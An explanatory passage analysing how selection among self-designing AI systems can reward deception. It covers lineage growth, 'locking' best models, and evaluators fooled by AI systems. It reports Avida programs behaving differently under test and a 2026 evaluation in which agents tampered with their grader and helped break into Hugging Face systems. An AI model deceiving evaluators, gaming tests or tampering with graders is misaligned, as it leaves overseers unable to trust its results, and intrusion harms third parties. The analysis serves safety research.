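Under these conditions, rewarding the best systems can leave people with worse ones. Suppose design A has a fitness of 3, but the successors it designs, and all their descendants, have a fitness of 1. Design B and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. With one of each, the average fitness is 2.5. The next generation contains three successors of A and two of B, so the average drops to 1.4, even though the people allocating computing power correctly identified A as the better system. B's line then keeps doubling while A's stays the same size, so the average climbs back towards 2 but never returns to 2.5.

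Harris therefore measures long-term success by what he calls the lineage exponent. If Z(s) is the number of descendants that one copy of a design has after s generations, then

lineage exponent = the limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s increases

A line's exponent is its long-run growth factor per generation, which is 1 for design A and 2 for design B. Because growth multiplies from one generation to the next, fluctuations in fitness lower the exponent. A line whose average fitness alternates between 4 and 1 has an exponent of 2, the square root of 4 × 1, so it loses to a line with a constant fitness of 2.5, even though both average 2.5. Harris proves that a line with a higher exponent than all the others combined eventually takes over. He also proves that no design can have a higher exponent than its ancestors, because an ancestor's line already includes everything its descendants will produce.

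Average fitness can also fall forever. If every system designs only one successor, slightly less fit than itself, people have no fitter successor to choose.

Harris adds a condition, η-locking, that does guarantee improvement. At least a fixed share η of each design's successors must be locked copies, which have the same fitness as the original and produce only further copies of themselves. If fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness converges on the highest level the designs can reach. In the example, if a tenth of A's successors were locked copies of A, their number would triple every generation, and they would outnumber B's whole line by the sixth.

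A weaker condition requires only that a share η of each design's successors be at least as fit as their parent. The long-run growth factor is then at least η times the highest reachable fitness. If η is 10% and the highest fitness is 3, the guaranteed factor is only 0.3, so the population could still shrink by 70% in each generation. Keeping some good successors is much less useful than keeping exact copies that can't change.

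Developers could approximate locking by storing every model's parameters and continuing to run the best models unaltered. The criterion that people use to allocate computing power would then prevail over the systems' own tendencies in designing successors. Almost all the systems would become fit, but not necessarily all, and Harris points out that if a single badly misaligned program could cause a catastrophe, the expected outcome might still be terrible. If fitness has no upper limit, even this result can fail, because new designs may keep outgrowing the locked copies while also producing large numbers of useless successors.

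### Selecting for capability and deception together

Locking is useful only if the systems that receive the most computing power are also the ones that benefit people most. Harris considers evaluators whom AI systems can deceive, and splits fitness into two parts:

fitness = contribution from capability + contribution from deception

Suppose capability contributes 2 to the fitness of a good design, and misleading the evaluators contributes another 0.5. The capable, deceptive design leaves 2.5 copies for every 2 its honest equivalent leaves. After ten generations, the ratio of deceptive to honest copies has grown about ninefold (1.25¹⁰). Harris proves that, with locking and a limit on fitness, both contributions converge on their maximum. Selecting more strictly for the evaluators' favourite systems would speed this up.

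The proof assumes that a system's capability and deceptiveness can vary independently. Real systems might face a trade-off between them. If keeping up a deception used enough computing power to reduce capability's contribution from 2 to 1.4, the deceptive design would leave only 1.9 copies and lose to the honest one. Evaluators who sometimes caught deception and withheld resources would have a similar effect. As in Lo and Zhao's model, the result depends on whether a system gains more from deceiving people than it loses.

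Harris suggests removing that gain by basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. A system gains nothing from charm or false reassurance if its evaluator only reads a benchmark score. He accepts that this would not stop reward hacking, but argues that it would remove the pressure to deceive human evaluators.

Avida shows that this protection may be limited. Ofria's test was automatic and measured copying speed, an objective quantity, yet programs evolved that behaved differently in the test than outside it. People still drew a false conclusion from the results, although no program had gained anything by influencing anyone's judgement. For someone relying on a safety test, a system that behaves differently during the test is about as dangerous as one that deceives the inspector.

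More capable systems may also attack the test. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 AI agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 agents also helped break into live systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If developers had chosen which agents to copy by their grades alone, they would have favoured any whose tampering succeeded, though the evaluation is not evidence that selection had spread such behaviour.

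Objective criteria work better when systems can't see or reach them. The private scores in AIDE² probably helped reduce reward hacking. But hiding a score doesn't protect qualities it leaves out. The token market of Pilgrim and colleagues used an objective criterion, the number of tokens in an answer, and the agents' arithmetic collapsed.

Many qualities people want from an assistant, such as candid advice, have no objective test. Even where a test exists, it may not be the only thing that determines which models get copied. A company could choose its next model only by benchmark scores, which would remove any reward for flattering its own evaluators. But once the model was on sale, customers would judge it by talking to it, and their choices would reward flattery again.
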